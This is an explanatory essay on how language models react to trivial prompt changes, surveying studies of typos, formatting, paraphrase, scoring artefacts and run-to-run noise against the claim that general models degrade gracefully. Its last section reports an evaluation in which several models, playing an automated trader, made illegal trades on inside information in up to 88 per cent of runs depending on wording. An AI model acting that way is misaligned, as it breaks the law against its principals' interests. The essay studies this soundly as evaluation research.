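# Sensitivity to trivial input changes and the claim that general AI models degrade gracefully

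## What do brittleness and graceful degradation mean, and what is claimed for general models?

A system is brittle when its performance collapses soon after conditions leave the range in which it works. It degrades gracefully when its performance declines gradually, in proportion to the difficulty or the damage. Older automation did one narrow job and failed abruptly outside it, whereas general AI models are commonly thought to degrade gracefully as their tasks get harder.

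The general models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text and answer by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. The text given to a model is called its prompt, and it includes the instructions, the question and any attached material. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, ChatGPT was the first chatbot of this type that the public could easily use, and it could answer questions, write essays and poems, and do students' homework. But the answers of such models can change when someone rewords the prompt, pads it with irrelevant text or adds a specially chosen string of characters, even if a person would consider the change unimportant. Whether this counts against graceful degradation depends on the definition, and people have used the phrase in several ways.

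### The edge of the envelope

The most careful vocabulary comes from resilience engineering, the study of how hospitals, power grids, spacecraft and other complex systems cope with surprise. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), David Woods observes that every system has finite resources and works in a changing environment, so it has a performance envelope, the range of conditions within which it works as intended. The boundary is the zone at the edge of that range, and it may be blurred, moving or misunderstood. Brittleness is "a rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push the system past the boundary.

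On this definition, a high score on ordinary cases is no evidence against brittleness. A program that gets 99 per cent of routine cases right may still fail badly at the first unusual one, and a mediocre program may perform about equally well over a very wide range. Woods also distinguishes the boundary from people's estimates of where it lies, which he says easily become "misplaced and overconfident". He holds that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realize. This is partly because nurses, operators and engineers see trouble coming and fill the gaps, so the record looks better than it would if the system had worked alone. His evidence consists of case studies, many of them from emergency rooms and intensive care. They justify a general suspicion of brittleness, but they include no measurements of language models.

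Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, meaning that a system adapts so that it can keep working past its old boundary. An emergency room does this when it responds to a mass casualty event by calling in staff, changing its priorities and working in a different way. Graceful degradation, which is easily confused with this, is a gradual decline, as when the emergency room treats each patient a little more slowly as the queue grows. Such a decline can come before a collapse. As demands use up a system's capacity to respond, it approaches what Woods calls saturation, and it may fail suddenly once it has nothing further to draw on. A smooth performance curve over the tested range is therefore weak evidence about performance beyond it.

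### Expert systems and their rivals

In the 1980s, AI researchers used the word "brittle" to describe expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, typically as rules. Each rule pairs a pattern with an action, which the program carries out when the pattern matches the facts it holds. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) thought such programs often performed very impressively within their domains. He called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and because "they usually don't recognize their own limitations".

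McCarthy's example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But it had concepts only for things like bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, and none for illness or death. When a user entered a bacterium that its builders had not included, MYCIN printed "unrecognized response". When a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely be dead long before then.

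Both cases lie outside MYCIN's envelope, but the cholera case is much worse. A physician who sees an error message knows at once to look elsewhere, whereas the tetracycline looks like any other prescription. McCarthy added that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well, an early example of Woods's point that people fill the gaps.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described the same weakness as brittleness on problems that a program's builders had not foreseen. They proposed to cure it with an enormous hand-built store of common sense. They reasoned that people whose expert knowledge runs out fall back on more general knowledge, which is less powerful but still of some use. That is a fair description of graceful degradation in a human expert, and it links such degradation to breadth of knowledge. The same link makes the modern claim about general models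 plausible.

Connectionists proposed a different solution to brittleness. They built networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, which stored knowledge in the weights instead of in written rules. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, count brittleness among the failings of rule systems that drew researchers to networks in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Connectionism* describes the supposed advantage: "Noisy input or destruction of units causes graceful degradation of function." In classical computers, by contrast, noise and lost circuitry typically cause catastrophic failure.

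That line joins two separate properties. The first is resistance to damage, which means that a network still works after losing some of its units or connections. This follows fairly naturally when each memory is spread over many connections, since losing a few weakens the output without wiping it out. The second is tolerance of imperfect input, which means that an intact network still gives a good answer to a faulty question. Only the second property is relevant to prompts, and a network could have little of it despite being very resistant to damage.

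Bechtel and Abrahamsen demonstrated tolerance to bad input with a small network, designed by James McClelland, that stored facts about 27 members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. They tried to retrieve George's name by describing him as a divorced Jet in his thirties with a junior high school education. George was in his twenties, and the description fitted nobody exactly. The network still reached the best match despite the wrong age. After 70 rounds of updating, the most active units were those for George and for Jim, whose recorded properties were identical to George's, both at 0.31.

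The runner-up was Al, at 0.30. Al was a married Jet in his thirties with a junior high school education. If the description had also wrongly called George married, it would have fitted Al perfectly, and Al would have been the best match instead of George. So even in this favorable example, a gradual shift in activations can abruptly change the name that comes out.

Critics were not persuaded that networks had the advantage at all. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), listed sensitivity to damage and noise as one complaint against rule-based models and the failure to degrade gracefully as another. By graceful degradation they meant that people who can't do a task perfectly "nonetheless do something reasonable". They answered the complaints separately:

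- Resistance to damage depends on how a machine physically stores its symbols, and a rule-based system can spread its storage as widely as a network can.
- Rules need not be all-or-nothing. A program could activate each rule according to how nearly its conditions hold.
- The connectionist models of the day were "every bit as graceless in their modes of failure". Their example was a model by McClelland and Kawamoto that failed unnaturally on incomplete information.

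One model is weak evidence for so broad a charge. Their more interesting suggestion is that the psychological models of the time may have lacked the ability to respond sensibly once their limited stock of methods ran out. If so, graceful degradation comes from broad competence, much as Lenat and colleagues thought, and a model doesn't degrade gracefully merely because it is a neural network.

### A weak claim and a strong one

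The claim that today's general models degrade gracefully has a weak and a strong form. The weak claim is that average performance falls slowly as inputs get worse. The strong claim is that there are no abrupt, hidden failures in ordinary use. The technical literature tends to blur the two. According to the survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a robust model should give consistent results on altered data or lose less performance on it, but consistency is a much stricter requirement than a smaller drop in average performance. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines robustness partly as the capacity "to maintain consistent performance", without specifying whether the score or the individual answers must stay the same.

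Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and then 88 after somebody rewords them all. It may have lost two correct answers, or lost ten and gained eight. The average is the same either way, but in the second case ten people who had been getting a right answer now get a wrong one, for no reason they could see.

Researchers do make the weak claim and support it with measurements. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested how well models detect events in Bengali news text, with and without spelling noise and speech-recognition errors. It credits generative language models with "considerably greater resilience" than encoder models, an older design that labels text instead of writing it. On noisy text, the best encoder fell 14.6 points, from 68.9 to about 54, while a small Llama model fell only 2.7, from 57.6 to about 55. The two therefore finished almost level, and the Llama model lost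 less partly because it started lower. In *CodeCrash* (2025), larger models lost less than smaller ones when researchers disturbed the code the models were reasoning about.

A gradual decline can also be interpreted pessimistically. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found that most models' performance on mathematics problems fell in a roughly straight line as the disturbance grew. Although this decline was proportionate, the paper presents it as evidence that the models are exceptionally sensitive, above all to added numbers.

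The strong claim is harder to find stated in full, and sources usually imply it with an adjective. Mind Matters' *Why ChatGPT Is Killing Off Traditional AI* (2023) states that the statistical approach "is not, after all, 'brittle'", though it also insists that ChatGPT doesn't know anything. Teaching slides from Northwestern University, *Large Language Models vs Symbolic AI*, label language models "Robust, scalable" and symbolic AI "Fragile, difficult to engineer and scale up". They also call language models "Black-box, unpredictable", which is hard to reconcile with "robust" if that means free of surprises. Neither source explicitly promises anything about ordinary use, but a reader deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised could easily infer such a promise, and evidence for the weak claim would not be enough to support it.

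In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods complains that people have long played down brittleness by claiming that "the next advance in AI, algorithms, or control theory" will produce systems that escape it. The history above partly supports him, since people had the same hope for common-sense databases and neural networks. But his examples of collapse are the Columbia space shuttle accident and a failure of the Texas energy system, neither of which involved anything like a language model. His complaint is a reason to ask for evidence about general models, but we can't tell from it what that evidence will show.

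### Changes that should not matter

Researchers gather that evidence by perturbation, which means deliberately changing an input to see whether the output changes. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it leaves the task and its correct answer the same. For example, the correct answer to "A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" remains 10:15 under every change in this table.

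| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | "A trian leaves at 9:40 and tkaes 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" |
| Rewording | "A train departs at 9:40 on a 35-minute journey. What is its arrival time?" |
| Format or order | The same question with four possible answers, listed in a new order |
| Irrelevant text, or a distractor | "The train is painted green," added before the question |
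| Adversarial string | An odd run of characters after the question, which a search program selected because it made the model fail |

Users make most of these changes by accident. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists paraphrases, synonyms, inserted or deleted words and reordered options as minor modifications that can drastically change an answer. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that the damage depends strongly on which part of the prompt is changed. Adversarial strings are different because someone has to search for them. They show a model's worst case, which is its performance on the most damaging input a search can find, while random typing errors show something nearer the average case. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

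### Three tests of gracefulness

"Graceful" bundles together at least three properties, and each needs a test of its own.

**Steepness** is how fast performance falls as the input gets worse. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested a Qwen3 model, with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, on school mathematics problems containing typing errors. Accuracy was 94 per cent on clean text, and 48, 30, 12 and 1 per cent at typo strengths of 30, 50, 70 and 100. There was no sudden drop between 30 and 100, but almost half of the accuracy had gone by 30, and the figures can't show whether the fall before that was smooth. Shuffling at a nominal strength of 30 left accuracy at 72 per cent, so equal nominal strengths need not mean equal difficulty for a model or a human reader.

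**Location** is whether performance falls where a person would expect trouble. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) ran 4,473 tests, arranged in five levels of severity, on four models that are now well behind the best. Accuracy declined gently through level four. At level five, which included questions with impossible premises, it dropped to 65 per cent for o4-mini, from 98 on unaltered questions, and to between 41 and 46 per cent for the other three. Part of that drop comes from the test design, because level five introduced a new kind of problem. But the drop is still in an understandable place, and users can learn to be careful with questions that may have no answer, which they can't do in the same way with the order of four multiple-choice options.

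**Warning** means that something tells the user the system has reached its boundary. The sign might be a refusal, a low stated confidence or an answer so garbled that nobody would act on it. MYCIN gave a warning when it printed "unrecognized response", but not when it prescribed tetracycline for cholera. An electrical fuse fails abruptly, but it is useful because it fails at a known load and the lights go out. A model whose average accuracy slips from 95 to 93 per cent degrades far more gradually, but if its new errors read exactly like its correct answers, a user can't tell which answers are wrong.

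## How much do rewording, typos and formatting change test scores?

The first large studies of this question, published in 2023 and 2024, reported very large effects. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts: colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters, and whether a list ran A, B, C or I, II, III. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 classification tasks and subtracted the worst layout's accuracy from the best's, a figure they call the spread. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In a task that involved identifying which of four kinds of stereotype a passage concerned, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised a model's accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had a median spread of 6.4 points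 over 320 layouts.

Using one good layout for every model would not solve this. When one layout beat another with one model, it also did so with a second model in only 56 to 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

For *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write about 200 versions of the instruction for each task, removed the faulty ones by hand, and ran 20 models on about 6.5 million prompts. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the score of one Flan-T5 model by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger one by 46. On another task, the model T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. A later review, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

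Some of these scores look too low to reflect a model's ability. Mizrahi and colleagues asked an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, which of two words rhymed with a third. It scored 8 per cent when a comma came before the two candidates and 85 per cent when a colon did. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the score of 8 probably doesn't measure ignorance of rhymes. The model may have replied in a form that the scoring program did not accept. The comma also makes the question ambiguous. "Which word is a rhyme for 'cat', 'hat' or 'dog'?" could be a request for a new word that rhymes with one of the three.

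Sclar and colleagues had already found a sign that scoring matters. They mostly scored by ranking, which checks whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other permitted options. When they required the output to begin with exactly the right answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy also rose and fell with how often a model produced any permitted answer. The stricter rule reversed the result for the stereotype task, where accuracy was 61 per cent with the colons and 33 per cent without them.

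So a score can change because of the model's sensitivity to form, the scoring program, a shift in meaning, or chance. The more recent studies disagree mainly about how much each cause contributes.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench*, revised in October 2026, covers more kinds of change than the earlier work and includes two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Both now have successors, but they are much stronger than anything in the studies above. The other six models come from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, which anyone can download. The researchers applied four kinds of perturbation to six sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from school science to logic and graduate-level physics:

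- **Word-level noise:** typing errors, missing function words such as "of", words run together or split, and extra spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Augmentation:** a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal, or a paraphrase with added explanation.
- **Paraphrase:** a new version of the question by GPT-4o, with different words, different grammar or no restrictions.

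To check that these changes preserved meaning, the researchers had GPT-5 review 2,400 questions containing the four types of word-level noise most likely to do harm. It judged that all but five still contained everything needed to reach the original answer. Three human experts reviewed a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94 per cent of cases. In the rare failures, the noise had, for example, damaged "greater than" or removed "of" between two quantities.

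The check shows that a careful reader could still answer the questions, but not that the changes are trivial. The default settings give each word a one-in-two chance of a typo and insert one to ten spaces after about one character in ten, and few people send messages with that many errors.

The table shows the loss from the worst variant of each kind, in percentage points, after averaging over the six question sets. The models saw no worked examples.

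| Model | Accuracy on clean text | Word-level noise | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

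Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points to word-level noise but only 0.38 to paraphrase. The 6.49-point loss comes from inserted runs of spaces. Typing errors lowered Claude's score by 4.28 points, split or merged words by about 1.9, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.19. The average loss across all six types of word-level noise was 3.2 points, about half the figure in the table. Padding the text with spaces raised Claude's score by 1.46 points, which is a good reason not to read much into differences of a point or two.

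GPT-5 is the exception on paraphrase. Personas, emotional appeals, paraphrases, merged words and spaces around punctuation each lowered its score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points. A lucky clean run is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5's three padded runs all scored within a point of it. The sensitivity may therefore be real, at least with GPT-5's internal reasoning at the lowest setting. Many testers use that setting because it is cheap, but we can't tell from these results how GPT-5 does when it reasons at length. The loss also varied a lot between question sets. When the researchers resampled the six sets, the 95 per cent interval for the paraphrase loss ran from 0.69 to 12.35 points.

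The smaller models' large losses from padding are suspicious for the same reason as the rhyme result. *Brittlebench* counts an answer only if the model puts its chosen letter inside a special tag. With worked examples in the prompt, adding quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33 per cent to 11. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the scoring program probably failed to find many of the answers. A model that stopped following the required format would still cause problems for a user, particularly if another program had to read the output, but that wouldn't mean the model no longer knew the answer.

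Scores changed even more on tasks in which the model writes freely. On a set of programming problems, word-level noise cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37 per cent to 1 per cent. The models had copied the broken spacing into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which won't run even though the logic is right. On school mathematics problems, padding cut the same model's score from 65 per cent to 20 per cent, yet Llama 3.3 70B gained 12 points from augmentation. The clean scores on these problems are oddly low, given that a Qwen3 model scored 94 per cent on clean school mathematics in the typing-error experiment described earlier. A scoring program that misses many correct answers could explain both the low clean scores and the large changes.

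Accuracy fell as the researchers added more noise. Typing errors lowered it fairly steadily, whereas quotation marks caused sharper drops once there were enough of them.

### Does written reasoning help?

A model that writes out its reasoning might repair a damaged question before answering it. *Brittlebench* tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, using typing errors, missing function words and extra spaces. Reasoning helped, but only slightly:

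| | Clean text | Noisy text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| With written reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

The improvement of 0.41 points is statistically significant because the test was large, but it looks even smaller if we count errors. Without reasoning, noise raised the error rate from 8.00 to 10.79 per cent, an increase of 35 per cent. With reasoning, the rate rose from 6.98 to 9.36 per cent, an increase of 34 per cent. Reasoning removed about one error in eight with or without noise, so the proportional effect of the noise barely changed. The researchers also had GPT-5 grade the written reasoning, which scored about two points out of 100 lower on noisy questions. Their explanation is that reasoning helps against noise only if the noise hasn't already spoiled the reasoning.

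In the main test, the same three types of noise lowered scores by an average of 5.1 points, about twice the loss in this test. Two differences may explain the gap. This test left out questions where the program could not extract an answer, so formatting failures did not count as errors. It also pooled all the questions, which gives the largest sets the most weight, while the main test weighted the six sets equally. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes.

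### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

*Brittlebench* uses the law of total variance to separate questions that a model always gets wrong from those it gets right only in some forms.

Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the fraction of a question's forms that the model gets right. The variance of the answers to that question is p(1 − p), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and highest, at 0.25, if it is right half the time. The average of p(1 − p) over all the questions is the variance within questions, and the variance of the p values is the variance between questions. They add up to the total variance, m(1 − m), where m is the overall accuracy. The brittleness share is the variance within questions divided by the total variance.

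Suppose a model answers four questions in five forms each.

| Question | Right answers out of five | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets 13 of 20 answers right, so m is 0.65 and the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. Only on question 3 does the model's score depend on the form of the question. The variance there is 0.24, which averages to 0.06 over the four questions, so the brittleness share is 0.06/0.2275, or 26 per cent. The other 0.1675 arises because questions 1 and 2 are easy for this model and question 4 is hard.

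Now suppose a better model gets question 4 right in all five forms and does the same as before on the rest. Overall accuracy rises to 0.9, so the total variance falls to 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The variance within questions is still 0.06, so the brittleness share rises to 67 per cent. The share rose because the model improved, even though no question became more sensitive to its form.

A model that guesses at random can also have a high share. With four options, every question has a p of about 0.25, so nearly all the variance lies within questions. The expected share would be above 90 per cent with 15 forms per question.

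*Brittlebench* reports shares of roughly half for most of the open-weight models and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones. The shares exceed half for two question sets, MMLU and GPQA, which the paper suggests many models have already mastered. That may be true of some models, but guessing would also produce high shares, and the weaker models surely guess on some of GPQA's graduate-level science. Harsher perturbations also raise the share, as the researchers acknowledge. It is therefore risky to compare shares between models of different accuracy or between studies with different perturbations.

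The variance within questions is easier to interpret than the share, because doubling it gives the probability that two forms of a question, each drawn at random from the full set, would produce one right answer and one wrong one. In the example, that probability is 12 per cent both before and after the model learns to answer question 4.

### How much comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring methods, not models, cause most of the reported sensitivity. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the way they asked for an answer. They then scored the results in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the permitted options or looked for an answer in a fixed format. In the second method, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash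 read the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

The scoring method made a large difference for some models. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, because twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03.) The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

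The problem here is automatic scoring that is too rigid. Hua and colleagues scored a set of mathematics problems with a program that simplifies algebraic expressions and recognizes equivalent ones. Rankings were almost equally stable with the program and the judge, at 0.96 for both. A well-designed scoring program can therefore avoid most of the artefact without a second language model.

A judge can also be unstable. *JudgeSense* (2026) objects that Hua and colleagues' solution relies on a judge whose own sensitivity to wording still has to be measured. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two equivalent prompts to ask judges which of two responses was better, and the preferred response changed in 5 of 20 cases. However, choosing the better of two responses is more a matter of taste than comparing a response with a known answer. In Hua and colleagues' results, Gemini's standard deviation on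 the science questions was 0.020 with Gemini as judge and 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, so some of the apparent variation came from the judging. The choice of judge made almost no difference for the other six models.

In the strongest check, people graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six sets, in all 12 templates, and their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. But only 73 per cent of the questions received the same verdict under every template. The figure was 88 per cent for short factual questions and 52 per cent for GPQA. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence that templates hardly matter, and they are right about the average score. But for the other 27 per cent of questions, changing the template turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and a rigid scoring program can't be the cause because people did the grading.

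### How much comes from chance?

*Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once. In the worked example, the model got question 3 right in three forms out of five. Two of the forms may reliably make it fail, or it may have a 60 per cent chance of success in any form, in which case running the same prompt five times would typically also produce three right answers. One run per form isn't enough to tell which is true, so the paper calls its estimate an upper bound on the variance due to the perturbations.

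Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same law of total variance to split the variance in repeated runs into differences between questions and differences between a model's answers to the same question. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the second source of variance was usually larger, so averaging several runs can make a test much more precise.

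Run-to-run variation depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Even at zero, the least random setting, outputs can differ because of how the hardware processes requests. That is why *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) ran its tests 20 times under identical conditions. According to *M-GATE* (2026), repeated runs like these can change accuracy by a few points, but the variation left at temperature zero is mostly confined to the few questions where a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers.

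*Brittlebench* ran Claude at temperature zero, but users can't set GPT-5's temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). That study ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96 per cent in each run, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the requirements.

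Some recent experiments compared the effect of changing a prompt with the variation from repeating it, and the results depended heavily on the model. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) varied the practice examples that models saw before they judged 198 portraits. Verdicts changed for 14.4 per cent of portraits with GPT-5.4 and 11.4 per cent with GPT-5.5, only 1.2 to 1.3 times as many as when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed fewer verdicts, 6.8 per cent, but gave clearer evidence of sensitivity because this was at least three times its run-to-run variation. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which tested requests to use software tools, rewording produced about 11 times as much variation as repetition for Llama 3.3 70B and 58 times as much for Llama 3.1 8B. Rewording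 mostly changed which requests succeeded and had little effect on the average.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the results of Claude and the Llama models, but it could account for much of GPT-5's brittleness share. Chance affects average losses less, because random gains and losses mostly cancel out over thousands of questions. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends two controls for testing whether a particular change is responsible for different answers. Repeating the original prompt shows how much the answers vary anyway, and trying a harmless paraphrase shows how much they vary with any rewording.

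### Reporting the worst of several variants

Chance distorts results more when researchers report only the worst score. Imagine a test with 198 questions. On 40 of them, the model has an independent 50% chance of being right in each run, and it answers the rest the same way every time. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.25), or about 3.2 questions, which is 1.6 percentage points. The worst of five runs will on average fall about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or about 1.9 points, by chance alone. If each run used a different paraphrase, a careless tester would conclude that the worst paraphrase lowers the score by 1.9 points, even though none of them does.

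A spread exaggerates more, because it compares the luckiest result with the unluckiest. With ten runs of the same test, the expected gap between best and worst is 4.9 points. The gap shrinks on larger tests, to about 2.2 points with 1,000 questions, the size that Sclar and colleagues assumed for their tasks, and the same proportion of coin tosses. Their median spread of 7.5 points is well above that. But a spread also grows as researchers try more layouts. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 layouts to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread for about 17 per cent of tasks.

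The losses in the *Brittlebench* table are also the worst of three to six variants. Picking the worst probably exaggerates them only slightly, since the researchers first averaged over six question sets. Claude's worst paraphrase lowered its score by only 0.38 points, which leaves little room for exaggeration. For a typical user who writes a single prompt, the average over variants is a better guide than the worst, because that prompt is closer to a random draw. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly argue that the best variant matters to a developer who can test many prompts and keep one.

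If changes in form affect scores mostly at random, no variant should be consistently worse than the others. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports roughly this pattern for changes such as replacing spaces with tabs, which had only a minor effect on performance. But the pattern doesn't hold for every perturbation in *Brittlebench*, where typing errors and missing function words lowered the average score of all eight models.

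### When a synonym changes the question

One result seems to contradict the finding that paraphrasing has little effect. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words in MMLU exam questions with synonyms, and the accuracy of 23 models fell by an average of 7.72 points. GPT-5-mini fell from 80.0 to 70.7 per cent. Changing the grammar lowered accuracy by only 1.64 points on average.

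Their own example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, suggests why. The altered version replaces the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", with "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Expectancy-value", with "Anticipation-benefit". These are the names of theories, and a psychology student could reasonably be confused by the new ones. The researchers had told the model that wrote the synonyms to preserve technical terms, but in this example it did not. *Brittlebench* also changed words in MMLU and five other sets, but it paraphrased the questions, and scores fell by 0.08 points for Claude and 0.45 for Qwen3 32B.

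Kostić and colleagues' reading test was better controlled. The answer appears in a passage, and they kept its wording intact. Synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points on a measure that gives credit for partial matches, and grammatical changes lowered them by 2.7. So rewording can have a real effect, but the 7.72 points on MMLU probably come partly from questions whose meaning had changed.

### Where the studies agree

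Hua and colleagues tested neither typing errors nor missing words, so their results are not evidence against most of the losses *Brittlebench* found from word-level noise. Both studies tested rewording, and their average results agree fairly well. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation across Hua and colleagues' templates for the science questions was about one percentage point or less for six of the seven models. In *Brittlebench*, no model except GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points to its worst paraphrase when it answered without worked examples. The spreads of tens of points in the older studies came from weaker models, and often from stricter scoring.

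They also agree that individual answers are less stable than average scores. *Brittlebench* finds substantial variance within questions even for the commercial models, though some of it is chance. In Hua and colleagues' human grading, at least one of the 12 templates led to a different verdict in 27 per cent of the questions. For those questions, two templates picked at random would give different verdicts one time in six if only one template disagreed with the other 11, and slightly more than half the time if the templates split evenly. As a rough estimate, then, a user who switched from one template to another would see a right answer become wrong, or a wrong answer become right, in 5 to 15 per cent of all the questions.

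## Do such changes alter a model's advice and conduct?

An examiner can check a model's answers against a key, but a person who asks a model for medical advice or lets it trade shares usually cannot, and never sees what a slightly different prompt would have produced. Researchers therefore present the same situation to a model many times in different words and count how often it gives certain advice or takes a certain action. The wording made a very large difference in some of these experiments and no detectable difference in others.

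### An offer of inside information

In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, a study for the Aithos Foundation, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) tested whether models would break the law, using a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published in 2023. The model plays an automated trader at a firm close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about a coming merger and adds that management would be unhappy to discover any trading on inside information. The model then chooses whether to buy the shares.

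The researchers wrote 36 altered versions of the scenario and ran each one 300 times on each of seven models. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 made no illegal trades under some versions but traded illegally in 70 to 88 per cent of runs under others. Qwen3 235B also varied widely. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused however the scenario was worded. Chance can't explain gaps this large. If the wording had no effect, the highest and lowest rates would typically be no more than about 12 percentage points apart with 300 runs per version.

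It is less clear whether the edits preserved the meaning. The edit that most clearly did was changing the firm's name, which has no bearing on whether the trade is legal. Llama 3.3 made the trade in 43 per cent of runs when the firm was called Meridian Partners, 53 per cent for Granite Capital, 77 per cent for WhiteStone Inc and 88 per cent for Phoenix Asset Management.

The full rewrites changed more than the style. In one, the tip came from "a contact" instead of "a reliable source", and the shares would "jump significantly" instead of "skyrocket". A weaker source and a smaller gain make the trade less tempting. The same rewrite made the decision more urgent by saying the announcement would come tomorrow, and it renamed the AI trader from Alpha to Gekko, the surname of the crooked financier in the film *Wall Street*. The trade is illegal in both versions, so a model that applied the rule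 would refuse both times. But a model whose behavior changed after such a rewrite might be responding to the temptation or to the role. Wording changes, which had the largest effects in the experiment, are also the most likely to have altered the situation.

In a follow-up, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Aithos wrote 200 more versions of the prompt, of various lengths, and ran each 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 made no illegal trades in its 20,000 runs. Llama 3.3 made them in more than 85 per cent of runs with the published prompt, but almost never with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made them in about 31 per cent of runs with the published prompt, but rarely or never when the prompt was much shorter or much longer.

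Aithos suspects that the published scenario was in the training data of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, and that this made them more likely to misbehave when tested on it. That is possible, but Claude 3 Haiku, whose training data predate the publication, also made more illegal trades with the published prompt and versions of similar length. The original scenario may be unusually good at provoking the behavior. A much shorter version also has less room for the details that put the trader under pressure. Someone testing Llama 3.3 would conclude that it nearly always commits this crime if they used only the published prompt, but hardly ever if they used only a short version.

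The zeros for Claude and GPT-5 are good evidence about this particular crime but weaker evidence of stability in general, because a change of wording is unlikely to change the decision of a model that is nowhere near making the trade.

### What repeated baselines add

Run-to-run variation affects these experiments as it does test scores, and its effect is much larger when there are few runs. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time regardless of the wording. If a tester runs two wordings four times each, the measured rates will differ by an average of 27 percentage points by chance alone. With 300 runs of each, the average difference is about 3 points.

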